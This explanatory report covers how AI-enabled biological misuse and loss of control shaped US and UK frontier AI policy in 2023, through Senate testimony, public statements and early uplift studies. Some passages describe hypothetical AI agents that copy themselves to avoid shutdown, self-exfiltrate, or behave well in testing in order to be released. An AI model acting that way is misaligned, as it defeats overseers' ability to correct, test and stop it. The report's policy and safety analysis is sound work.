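# How biological misuse came to headline US and UK frontier AI policy in 2023

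## What were the two fears, and what happened in 2023?

In 2023 the governments of the United States and the United Kingdom wrote their first policies for the most capable AI models, the kind that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. Officials worried about two large dangers, that someone might use a model to help make a biological weapon and that people might lose the ability to direct and stop AI systems. The biological danger came at or near the top of most of the documents that followed: company commitments to the White House in July, a US executive order in October, and an international declaration at Bletchley Park in England in November.

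British officials called these models "frontier AI". *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, defined the term as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It grouped the risks as societal harms (such as bias and lost jobs), misuse, and loss of control.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system that is doing what the person wants. For example, a man with a grudge and no laboratory training might ask a chatbot how to obtain and grow a dangerous virus, and the chatbot might help him. Specialists call the model's contribution "uplift", meaning how much better he does with the model than he would with other tools, such as a web search.

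Loss of control could happen without anyone intending harm. Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a system that takes long sequences of actions without a person approving each one) the job of keeping an online service running, and in training the agent has learned to treat its own shutdown as an outage to prevent. When engineers try to switch it off, it copies itself to computers elsewhere and keeps running. The underlying fault is misalignment, which means that the system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In 2023 this scenario was hypothetical. The UK government wrote that no AI system of the time could persist and replicate by itself, although research had found that agents could do some of the relevant tasks.

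People could also lose control of AI gradually. Organisations would hand decisions to AI systems because they are cheaper or more effective than people, the economy would come to depend on them, and taking control back would get harder each year. This could happen without any system resisting human control. British officials reasoned that for the faster route, a system would have to be both disposed to reduce human control and able to overcome countermeasures.

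That disposition could come from misalignment or from a bad actor who gives a system an objective such as preserving itself. In the second case the two fears overlap, because misuse may lead to loss of control. Officials also listed weapons design among the skills that could matter if a highly capable agent escaped human control, so a model's knowledge of biology is relevant to both fears.

The distinction still matters for policy because the two fears call for different remedies. To reduce misuse, a developer can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, and a company that makes DNA to order can check who is buying what. Neither measure does much about a system whose own goals have gone wrong. That problem calls for better ways to train and inspect models, and a reliable way to interrupt them. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, can help with both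 problems if the testers look for both.

Experts disputed both dangers. The UK government reported disagreement about how much AI would add to biological risk. Experts were more divided over loss of control. Many thought it very unlikely, some thought the subject distracted from present harms, and many others considered it a real possibility that could be permanent and catastrophic.

### Why biology stands apart from other weapons

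Governments group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under the initials CBRN. Chemical weapons poison people. Biological weapons use living agents, such as viruses and bacteria, or toxins that organisms make. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

A contagious virus multiplies in its victims and passes to others, so a small release can become an epidemic far from where it began. A nerve agent, by contrast, injures the people it reaches and then disperses. Not all biological agents are contagious. Anthrax bacteria can kill people who inhale them but rarely pass from one person to another, and a toxin such as ricin does not reproduce at all.

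The other difference is that biological materials and knowledge have many peaceful uses. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take a large industrial effort to produce and which governments guard closely. Biology has no comparable choke point. Batalis's *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how widely people learn the basic methods. American high-school students in advanced biology classes genetically engineer bacteria. More than 75,000 people have taken part in iGEM, an international competition in which teams design and build living systems. Workers in drug factories learn to grow and maintain living cells to strict quality standards, so a state that tried to restrict all these materials and skills would also restrict much of its medicine.

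Biological harm is possible without AI, for novices as well as experts, and Batalis's analysis starts from this point. But a novice who has read about a procedure may still fail to carry it out for lack of laboratory practice. Much of the argument over AI and biology depends on this gap between information and practical skill.

AI tools for biology also come in two kinds. Chatbots explain technical material in plain language, which helps beginners more than experts, and they are most useful for agents that scientists have already described. Biological design tools are specialised models that predict or design molecules and biological processes. In 2023 they required scientific and programming skill, so they were little use to beginners but could help an expert design something new. Some can be directly repurposed for harm, as when a user recalibrates a model that screens out toxicity so that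 it rewards toxicity instead.

### Policy at the start of 2023

Neither fear had much place in the main policy texts when the year began. On 4 October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had issued a set of principles for automated systems, which the National Law Review described as non-binding. The White House OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* opened with harms that had already happened: patient-care systems that proved unsafe or biased, hiring and credit algorithms that reproduced old inequities, and the collection of personal data without consent. OSTP set out five protections:

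- safe and effective systems
- protection from discrimination by algorithms
- data privacy
- notice and explanation of automated decisions
- a human alternative, with a person to turn to when the system fails

None of the five is about weapons. The human alternative is a form of human control, but it applies to one citizen facing one bad decision, such as a refused benefit or a wrong medical record.

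The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its own guide, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), on 26 January 2023 under a law Congress passed in 2020. The framework is voluntary and applies to every sector. It covers the qualities that make an AI system trustworthy, including reliability, safety, security, privacy and the management of harmful bias. NIST treated risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It noted that the likelihood and severity of AI risks can each be high or low, so its definition includes rare catastrophes. NIST did not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, and left that to organisations, their regulators and the law.

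In Britain the main text was a white paper of 29 March 2023, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Ministers proposed five principles (safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a right to contest decisions) and asked existing regulators to apply them, with no new law at first. To illustrate the dangers, officials described six hypothetical cases:

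- a deepfake pornographic video
- an AI assistant that recommends a dangerous activity it found online
- a credit tool that treats applicants differently by race or gender
- household devices that record family life
- disinformation that weakens trust in democratic institutions
- cyber attacks that AI tools automate and enlarge

Only the cyber case resembles the misuse that became the main concern that autumn. The UK government also chose to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, because it reasoned that a chatbot summarising an article poses very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice. This approach works well for credit scoring but less well for a general model, where the danger comes from what any of its millions of users might ask it to do. The later frontier policies addressed the models themselves.

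Yet a single sentence in the long white paper does mention both fears. Officials planned a central team to monitor risks across the economy, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work) and "AI biosecurity risks". The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the sentence encouraging in a response published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

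### GPT-4 and two public warnings

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model, on 14 March 2023. It was clearly better than GPT-3.5, which had come out only months earlier. The UK government later noted that GPT-4 scored around the human median on calculus questions, where GPT-3.5 had scored below most people.

An open letter followed within days. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the labs did not agree to one quickly. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, co-signed the letter with hundreds of others on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from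 Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. The British white paper came out the same day. The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures.

The letter focused on loss of control. The signatories wrote that labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and they asked whether society should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They also raised propaganda and job losses. The letter did not mention biological weapons. The closest it came was a footnote on technologies that society has paused before, which lists gain-of-function research (experiments that give organisms such as viruses new or stronger abilities) alongside human cloning. The labs did not stop, but some of the letter's other requests, such as government tracking of both highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, lasted longer in policy.

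Over the next two months the heads of the leading AI companies met the leaders of both governments. In May President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to press them on their responsibility for safe products, according to a White House fact sheet. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reprinted the fact sheet with annotations as *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, discussed safety measures with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Industry Slice's *UK government acknowledges 'existential' risk of AI* mentions that meeting.

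The chief executives of those three companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, then signed a much shorter warning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced it on 30 May. The warning's single sentence called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

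The signatories did not say how AI might cause extinction, though people often remember the statement as a warning about runaway AI. The statement mentions pandemics as a comparison, and a reader could take "extinction from AI" to mean a system beyond human control, an engineered plague, or either. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had both in mind. In the press release, he spoke of the risk that future AIs could threaten human existence. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, reported that Hendrycks had also sent CBS MoneyWatch a list of pathways to large-scale harm that included AI-made bioweapons.

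By the end of May, prominent scientists and the heads of leading AI companies had publicly raised the most extreme form of the danger. The White House commitments, the executive order and the Bletchley Declaration all came later. Officials had therefore heard about the other fear before they gave biology such prominence, whatever their reasons for doing so.

### Main events of 2023

- 26 January: NIST publishes its AI risk management framework.
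- 14 March: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March: The Future of Life Institute dates its pause letter.
- 29 March: The UK government publishes its white paper on AI regulation.
- 4 May: The heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI meet Biden and Harris at the White House.
- 16 May: Sam Altman of OpenAI testifies before a US Senate subcommittee.
- 24 May: Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
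- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement.
- 7 June: The UK government announces that it will host a summit on AI safety.
- 21 July: Seven AI companies, Anthropic among them, make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- 25 July: Dario Amodei of Anthropic testifies before a US Senate subcommittee, four days after the commitments.
- Late October: The UK government publishes its discussion paper on frontier AI.
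- 30 October: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- 1–2 November: Governments meet at Bletchley Park and issue the Bletchley Declaration.

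## What did AI company leaders tell the Senate?

Ten weeks before Sam Altman of OpenAI testified, Jason Matheny told a Senate committee that AI could help people design biological weapons. Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that manages research centres for the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and had led White House policy on technology and national security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic later cited Matheny's testimony in his own.

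### Jason Matheny, 8 March

On 28 February, Matheny's *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2023) named advances in synthetic biology and advances in AI as two threats to the country. Eight days later, he linked the two threats in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), a written statement to the Senate's homeland security committee. He listed three dangers for which he thought the country was unprepared: new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and, last, advanced biological weapons. The last of his eight recommendations, after cyber defence, international standards and a way to track where powerful AI chips go, was more money for biosecurity and biodefence, because AI might help someone design pathogens far more destructive than natural ones.

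The hearing was mostly about topics other than biological misuse. According to the official record, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the other two witnesses described hiring tools that marked down women and a Michigan system that wrongly accused up to 40,000 people of benefit fraud. Gary Peters, the chairman, did ask how worried he should be about AI systems that find toxins or chemical warfare agents. In reply, Matheny talked about pathogens and China, and said he feared that states with fewer taboos than democracies would use AI to enhance a pathogen, perhaps to harm a particular ethnic group. He gave no example of such a weapon that AI had helped build, and Peters moved on to the privacy of biometric data.

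Matheny described a threat from a government with laboratories and trained scientists. Amodei later described a much larger group of people gaining skills that only experts had. The difference matters for policy because a chatbot that refuses dangerous questions may stop an amateur but does little about a state that can build its own model, while biodefence helps against both.

Matheny repeated the warning on 19 April to senators who oversee military cybersecurity. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) quoted him on "very capable biological weapons", again alongside cyber weapons and disinformation. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny told the same panel that new cyber weapons and bioweapons without reliable defences were what kept him up at night. He thought the most likely culprits would use models stolen from the United States or built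 with American technology.

He barely discussed loss of control in his March statement. He came closest when he proposed that federal agencies buy only AI systems with safeguards against "misbehaving due to accidents or adversaries".

### Sam Altman, 16 May

Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee, opened the May hearing with a recording of a software clone of his voice reading words written by ChatGPT. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he then called the loss of millions of jobs "perhaps the biggest nightmare". The law firm Akin Gump (2023) listed the senators' worries as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy, and economic and job security, but not biological weapons.

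Altman wanted a government agency to license the most capable models. He said lawmakers could base the licensing threshold on computing power, but he preferred to base it on what a model can do. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed him for examples. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Altman was reluctant, then offered two: a model that can persuade or manipulate people, and a model that "could help create novel biological agents".

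Self-replication came up in a different exchange, when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked Altman what rules he would write. Altman proposed safety standards for a new agency to enforce. The agency would block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", as SecurityWeek quoted him. Such models could copy themselves out of the company's computers and keep running elsewhere. In the transcript Hygonews published, he gave this as one example of a test a model would have to pass before release, with independent auditors to check the result.

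Under Altman's scheme, a developer would need a licence for a model that could help create a new pathogen, and a model that could copy itself would fail its safety test. He raised both dangers before the Senate without ranking them. Outside the hearing room, when asked for an example of "scary AI", he mentioned a system that could design new pathogens and another that could hack into computers, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*.

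### Anthropic at the UN, 18 July

Anthropic warned the United Nations before it warned Congress. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, briefed the Security Council on 18 July, at the Council's first formal meeting on AI. He said that a system that helps people understand biology may also help them build biological weapons. He gave misuse and unpredictable behaviour as separate reasons for governments to develop ways of testing AI systems, and he argued that states should not leave the technology to private companies alone.

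### Dario Amodei, 25 July

A week later Amodei appeared before Blumenthal's subcommittee. Anthropic and six other companies had made their voluntary commitments to the White House the previous Friday. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them:

- **Short term:** problems that exist already or soon will, such as bias, breaches of privacy and copyright, factual errors and propaganda.
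- **Medium term, in two to three years:** systems so good at science and engineering that people could misuse them for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology".
- **Long term:** systems that act with more and more autonomy and become harder to control, with a threat to humanity as a whole at the extreme. He put no date on this.

He wanted the senators to concentrate on the medium-term risks. He based his forecast on the pace of progress, estimating that developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that training methods became about twice as efficient each year. Together, those rates multiply to growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or roughly 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. These figures only describe what goes into a model, and can't be used to predict how much knowledge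 of virology it will have.

Amodei based his warning on a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon, he wrote, require specialist knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The experts examined whether current models could supply that knowledge, and the models could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from the trend, he saw "a substantial risk" that in two to three years AI systems would fill in all the missing pieces, enabling many more people to carry out a large-scale attack.

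The forecast applied only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Anthropic had already added some safeguards by training its models to be less likely to answer dangerous questions about biology and building systems to spot and block users who broke its rules. But Amodei doubted that every developer would do the same, and he pointed out that criminals or hostile states could steal a model or adapt one that its makers had published openly. He gave the senators no details of the study but offered them private briefings, and said that the officials who had already received one found the results "disquieting".

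He made three recommendations. The United States should secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the finished models on company servers. New models should have to pass safety tests during training and before release. The government should pay for research on testing, because nobody yet knew how to find all of a model's bad behaviour without releasing the model to the public. He accepted that strict tests might slow AI development substantially and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome".

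In his second recommendation, Amodei wanted testers to deal first with threats to national security, including the misuse of biology, computer systems and radioactive material, because of their "mix of imminence and severity". He presented other tests as optional. They "could" cover bias, misinformation and privacy, and they "could" measure whether autonomous systems are able to escape control, which he described as a way to begin "to get a handle on the risks of future systems".

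### Does practice on biology help with control?

Amodei had signed the extinction statement in May, and he told the senators that the long-term dangers "might sound like science fiction" but were at least potentially real. He led with other risks because long-term ones, he wrote, are abstract and distant, which makes them hard to handle as policy. He suggested that it may be best to approach them indirectly, through more imminent risks "that serve as practice for them".

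Testing models for biological misuse would give a government some real practice at testing for loss of control. Both require staff who understand AI and weapons, access to models before release, and legal power to stop a launch. The government would also learn that a weak test can be worse than none, since a model may seem harmless only because the testers asked poor questions. Amodei gave an example from his own company's work in biology, where he said the key was to bring in world experts and concentrate on a few things. In the hearing's official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he called testing "a scaffolding" on which Congress could build, starting with one danger and adding others.

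The two kinds of test measure different things. To test for biological misuse, an expert poses as someone who wants a weapon, asks the model for help, and grades the answers. The result shows what information the model contains and what it will tell people. To judge whether people could lose control of a system, testers need to know what it can do without human help and what it tends to do unprompted.

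Testing whether a model can copy itself is quite like the biology test. A tester can give the model a computer and some money and see whether it sets up a working copy of itself. Testing its disposition is much harder, because a system with goals of its own might behave well after working out that good behaviour leads to release. Grading answers about viruses doesn't prepare a tester for a model that is trying to pass. A model could also resist being switched off without knowing any biology.

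Loss of control was also less abstract than Amodei suggested. In the same document he wrote that Anthropic had already developed tests for early signs of long-term risks and had submitted its models to independent evaluators. He said the nonprofit Alignment Research Center was trying to build tests for whether a model could escape. Altman had described a concrete test to the same subcommittee in May. A law could have required both kinds of test from the start.

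Dealing with biological risks is useful practice for the harder problem of autonomy if that problem comes a good deal later, and Amodei was not sure that it would. He told Blumenthal that the risks from truly autonomous models were further off than the biological ones "but might not be a whole lot more than that".

His argument therefore holds for institutions and for tests of a model's capabilities, but not for its goals. He made a better case for putting biology first when he discussed testing, arguing that the danger was both near and severe. That case depends on the forecast, and so on the strength of Anthropic's evidence.

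### Bengio and Russell at the same hearing

The two professors who sat beside Amodei went straight to control. Yoshua Bengio said that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI might match human intelligence, from decades or centuries to "within a few years or decades". Severe harm could come about intentionally, through malicious people, or unintentionally, if a system develops strategies "misaligned with our values and norms". He gave the senators four things to regulate:

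- who has access to powerful systems
- how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend
- how much raw intellectual power it has
- how much it can affect in the world, directly or through people

In this scheme, limits on access mainly reduce misuse, better alignment mainly reduces loss of control, and limits on power and reach help with both. Bengio also wanted licences for developers and a network of secure laboratories, overseen by several countries, to study defences against "rogue AIs", because he expected some people to ignore any rules. He said regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". He called this his calculation but did not explain it at the hearing, so it is best read as a rough guess at the size of the effect.

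Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had spent most of the previous decade on the problem of how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. He reminded the senators that Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines that surpassed human abilities would take control. Russell compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to aliens who had emailed to announce their arrival.

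He then explained that designers give a system a fixed objective but specify it badly, and the system pursues it anyway, just as King Midas got exactly what he had asked for. Social media companies trained algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms did so by manipulating users. He considered the problem worse with language models because nobody knows what their objectives are. They probably pick up human goals as they learn to imitate people.

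Russell's proposals were as specific as anything Amodei said about biology, and they addressed biological misuse and loss of control together. He wanted a kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. He also wanted the government to make companies withdraw systems that break the rules, whether by defaming someone or by "helping terrorists build biological weapons". A company could sell the system again only after showing that the fault would not recur, which he thought would push developers to understand their own systems.

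The three witnesses largely agreed about the dangers. Bengio said that as models improve, bad actors will need less expertise in bioweapons to cause harm, and he wanted weapons specialists and AI researchers to work together. He and Amodei agreed that once a company openly publishes a model, it can no longer monitor how people use it or cut anyone off. The witnesses differed in what they emphasized, and Amodei spent almost all of his short opening remarks on biological risks and policies to address them.

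### What the senators and the press took up

Blumenthal took up both dangers and tended to merge them. He said people were frightened by the image of a machine "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating, potentially creating diseases". Later he imagined a superhuman AI that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own". Amodei had described a different scenario, in which a person does the harm and the model helps. When Blumenthal suggested that all three witnesses thought superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away, Bengio corrected him, saying it could be a few years but could also be a couple of decades.

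Blumenthal asked whether the law should require "safety brakes", a way to shut a system down. Amodei said yes, because testers would sooner or later pass a system that turned out to be unsafe. Blumenthal also asked about AutoGPT, a program that used ordinary chatbots to take actions on the internet. Amodei said it did not work very well yet but showed where the technology was going. Blumenthal then noted that Anthropic had used leading experts for its biology tests while another company, he said, had used graduate students, and he asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei supported a high standard of expertise but thought it was more important that officials could change a test if they found it did not work.

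The other three senators who asked questions had different priorities. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said his were workers, children, consumers and national security. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which Amodei agreed was at least 10 percent. Hawley said the "true nightmare" was control of AI by a few corporations. On national security, he asked about chip factories in Taiwan. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked election material and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and the livelihoods of Nashville musicians. Even Blumenthal's first question to the witnesses was about the 2024 election.

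Amodei repeatedly returned to his forecast. He told Hawley that new chip factories would take five to seven years, while some "very scary applications" were two to three years away. Near the end, Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do immediately. Amodei asked for tests covering everything from misinformation to autonomous replication. He also told the senators to keep 2025 or 2026 in mind as the date for the biological risks, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

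Reporters mostly led with biology. The headline of Bartz's Reuters story, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, describes Amodei's opening statement well but the senators' questions poorly, since only one of the four, Blumenthal, pursued the subject. Fox News opened with the possibility that AI was a few years from enabling biological attacks. The Washington Times (2023) also began with bioweapons and, like Amodei, placed existential risk in the long term. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) was a partial exception, because its first sentence raised the prospect of AI overtaking human intelligence before it mentioned weapons of mass destruction.

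The hearing also covered existential risk. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised the witnesses and senators for discussing it substantively, and quoted Russell on Turing as well as Amodei on biological attacks. Biology was easier to report because Amodei had presented a study, given a date and described a familiar kind of attacker, while Bengio's estimate for human-level AI ranged from a few years to decades.

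By the end of the year, senators were discussing the two fears together. On 6 December, after Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held a closed forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". The guests included a biosecurity expert.

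## How strong was the evidence behind the warnings?

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, was the biosecurity expert at Schumer's forum in December 2023. His company, Gryphon Scientific, had tested Anthropic's models for the study that Amodei described to the Senate. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), he wrote that he was "surprised and dismayed" by how much chatbots could tell people about biological weapons. He also wrote that nobody had yet run an experiment large enough to show how much this would help an attacker.

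The warnings of 2023 combined three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- **Models know more.** Experts can check this by questioning a model and marking its answers.
- **People do better with a model.** To check this, researchers have to compare people who have the model with similar people who have only the web.
- **Attacks become more likely.** This also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, whether they can do the laboratory work, and who might stop them. No single experiment can settle it.

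At the end of 2023, good evidence supported the claim about knowledge, but very little supported the claim about people. No direct evidence showed that AI had made an attack more likely.

### The demonstrations of 2022 and 2023

The earliest demonstration concerned chemical weapons. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues set an AI drug-design model to reward predicted toxicity. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the model proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules within six hours. It predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug design, notes that nobody made or tested the molecules. The experiment therefore showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but not whether its predictions were right. It was also weak evidence about what novices could do with chatbots, because professionals ran it using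 a specialised tool.

OpenAI published a safety report, or "system card", with GPT-4 in March 2023. Its testers had found that the model could produce weapons-related information that is public but hard to find, and that some research took hours less with GPT-4 than with a search engine. The card covered that comparison in a few sentences. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) cited the card as evidence that people could get such information out of a model, but said nobody knew whether models made the information more accessible than the internet already did.

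In June 2023, Soice, Rocha and colleagues reported on a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, conceived by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had one hour to ask chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and pointed the groups to published methods and commercial suppliers. They gave most of these answers freely, though some of the chatbots had been trained not to.

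Soice and colleagues called the exercise qualitative and kept no detailed record of the prompts. They based their paper on what each group reported at the end of the hour. Every group had chatbots, but participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is unclear which tool was responsible for the results. The exercise involved no laboratory work. The researchers acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert to reliably cause a pandemic, and they thought publication was safe partly because none of the four viruses was likely to cause one. Yet they concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified", a prediction about what untrained people could make that an hour of conversation does little to support.

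Gryphon's work for Anthropic was more thorough. From February 2023, staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology asked the models several dozen questions covering every stage of a biological weapon. They asked each one at least ten times, because a chatbot's answers can vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least sometimes, and a few critical ones nearly always. One tester, who had done postdoctoral research on a virus that could cause a pandemic, found that the models could solve common laboratory problems with that virus at the level of a postdoctoral researcher.

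The tests were good evidence that the models held dangerous knowledge. But Gryphon and Anthropic did not publish the questions, answers or scores, which might have helped an attacker, so outsiders had to trust the testers' judgement. Casagrande himself wrote that the tests could not show whether the knowledge was enough to help someone, or whether a search engine or even a library would have supplied it just as well.

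In the spring of 2023 he had given officials a more vivid briefing on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes him entering the White House grounds with a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe.

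The box added little evidence beyond the question-and-answer tests, though it made the danger easy to picture. The tubes held ingredients rather than a finished virus, and the person who collected them was an expert who could tell good advice from bad, while Amodei's warning was about people without that ability.

### The missing comparison

A novice who writes a plausible attack plan with a chatbot might have written an equally good one with the web alone. Finding out whether the chatbot helped requires a controlled comparison, ideally one whose judges do not know which participants had the chatbot.

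The UK government acknowledged in an October 2023 discussion paper that it was unclear whether frontier AI added anything to tools such as web search, "as studies do not yet control for this". Officials judged that existing systems had only a limited effect on biological and chemical risks, and that significant barriers remained for novel laboratory work. A roundtable at Bletchley Park about a week later reached a firmer conclusion. According to the UK government (2023) summary, GPT-4 and similar models make it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to design biological or chemical weapons. No controlled trial had yet shown this, though it may have been true.

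There were reasons to expect a chatbot to help a would-be attacker more than a search engine would. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, called this an open question but pointed out that a chatbot can combine many sources, explain them to a beginner, and raise things the user did not know to ask about. He gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, whose biological weapons programme failed. One suggested reason is that its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood a basic fact about the agent he was working with. A chatbot might have corrected him. The example also supports the sceptics, since even a trained scientist with an organisation behind him could not make a working biological weapon.

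Amodei went further than Sandbrink, telling senators that some of the necessary knowledge was not on Google or in textbooks. But Anthropic did not publish an example, and Gryphon's testers had not checked what a determined person could find without the model.

Casagrande based his main argument on how the models had improved over time. With the developers' help, Gryphon tested versions that simulated how the models had performed several months or a year earlier. On more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times, the older versions did significantly worse. He wrote that if Gryphon had done its study a year earlier, it would probably have judged the risk to be low, and that a year later, models that could truly help an attacker might already be on sale.

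The argument for acting before there is proof is a serious one, because proof might come too late. Officials had good reason to expect better answers from the next models, but less reason to expect that a novice could turn those answers into a weapon, because nobody had measured how better answers affected a novice's ability to build one.

### The first controlled trials

RAND, which Jason Matheny ran, was the first to publish a substantial comparison. Mouton, Lucas and Guest's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (October 2023) gave only preliminary findings. It reported that chatbots could produce worrying text, but left the practical effect of that text to future research. RAND published the results of the comparison in January 2024, after Biden had signed his executive order and the Bletchley summit had ended.

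For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) recruited 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers. They wrote four scenarios, including one with a doomsday cult and one with a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the web, another had the web and a chatbot that RAND called LLM A, and a third had the web and a different chatbot, LLM B. Teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

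Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the biological score *b* and the operational score *o* into a viability score, the geometric mean √(*b* × *o*), so a low score on either side pulled the result down. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave it 2.37 overall.

The teams with only the web averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 for the teams with a chatbot. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. None of the plans was good enough for an effective attack. RAND also found that the chatbots' troubling outputs generally matched what was already on the internet.

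But 12 teams is a very small sample. The published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8, which would be a sizeable improvement on 3.5. The results of three extra teams suggest that who was on a team mattered more than which tools it had. Two of them had chatbots but little experience of biology or AI, and their plans scored lowest and third lowest of all 15. The third team, made up of experts in getting round chatbots' refusals, scored highest, at 5.24. However, its biology score came mainly from careful reading of scientific papers, and only four experts marked its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores.

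The trial measured the chatbots' refusals as well as their knowledge. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers.

People drew different conclusions from the same exercise. Casagrande, whose company had worked on it with RAND, told senators in December that teams with a chatbot had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, but not the science. RAND's final scores fit this for LLM A, whose users equalled or beat the web-only teams on operations in all four scenarios. But LLM B's users did so in only two, and the overall viability scores show no benefit. Walsh (2024), discussing the limits of recent studies, quoted RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state group. The trial was too small to support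 such a broad claim. RAND was more careful in its list of findings, where it warned that the researchers had not measured how far the models were from being useful.

OpenAI's trial, published on 31 January 2024, was larger and more tightly controlled. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the web, and the other half could use only the web. Each person worked alone on five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Experts who did not know who had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10.

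| | Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | Gain in completeness with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 points | 0.82 points |
| Students | 0.25 points | 0.41 points |

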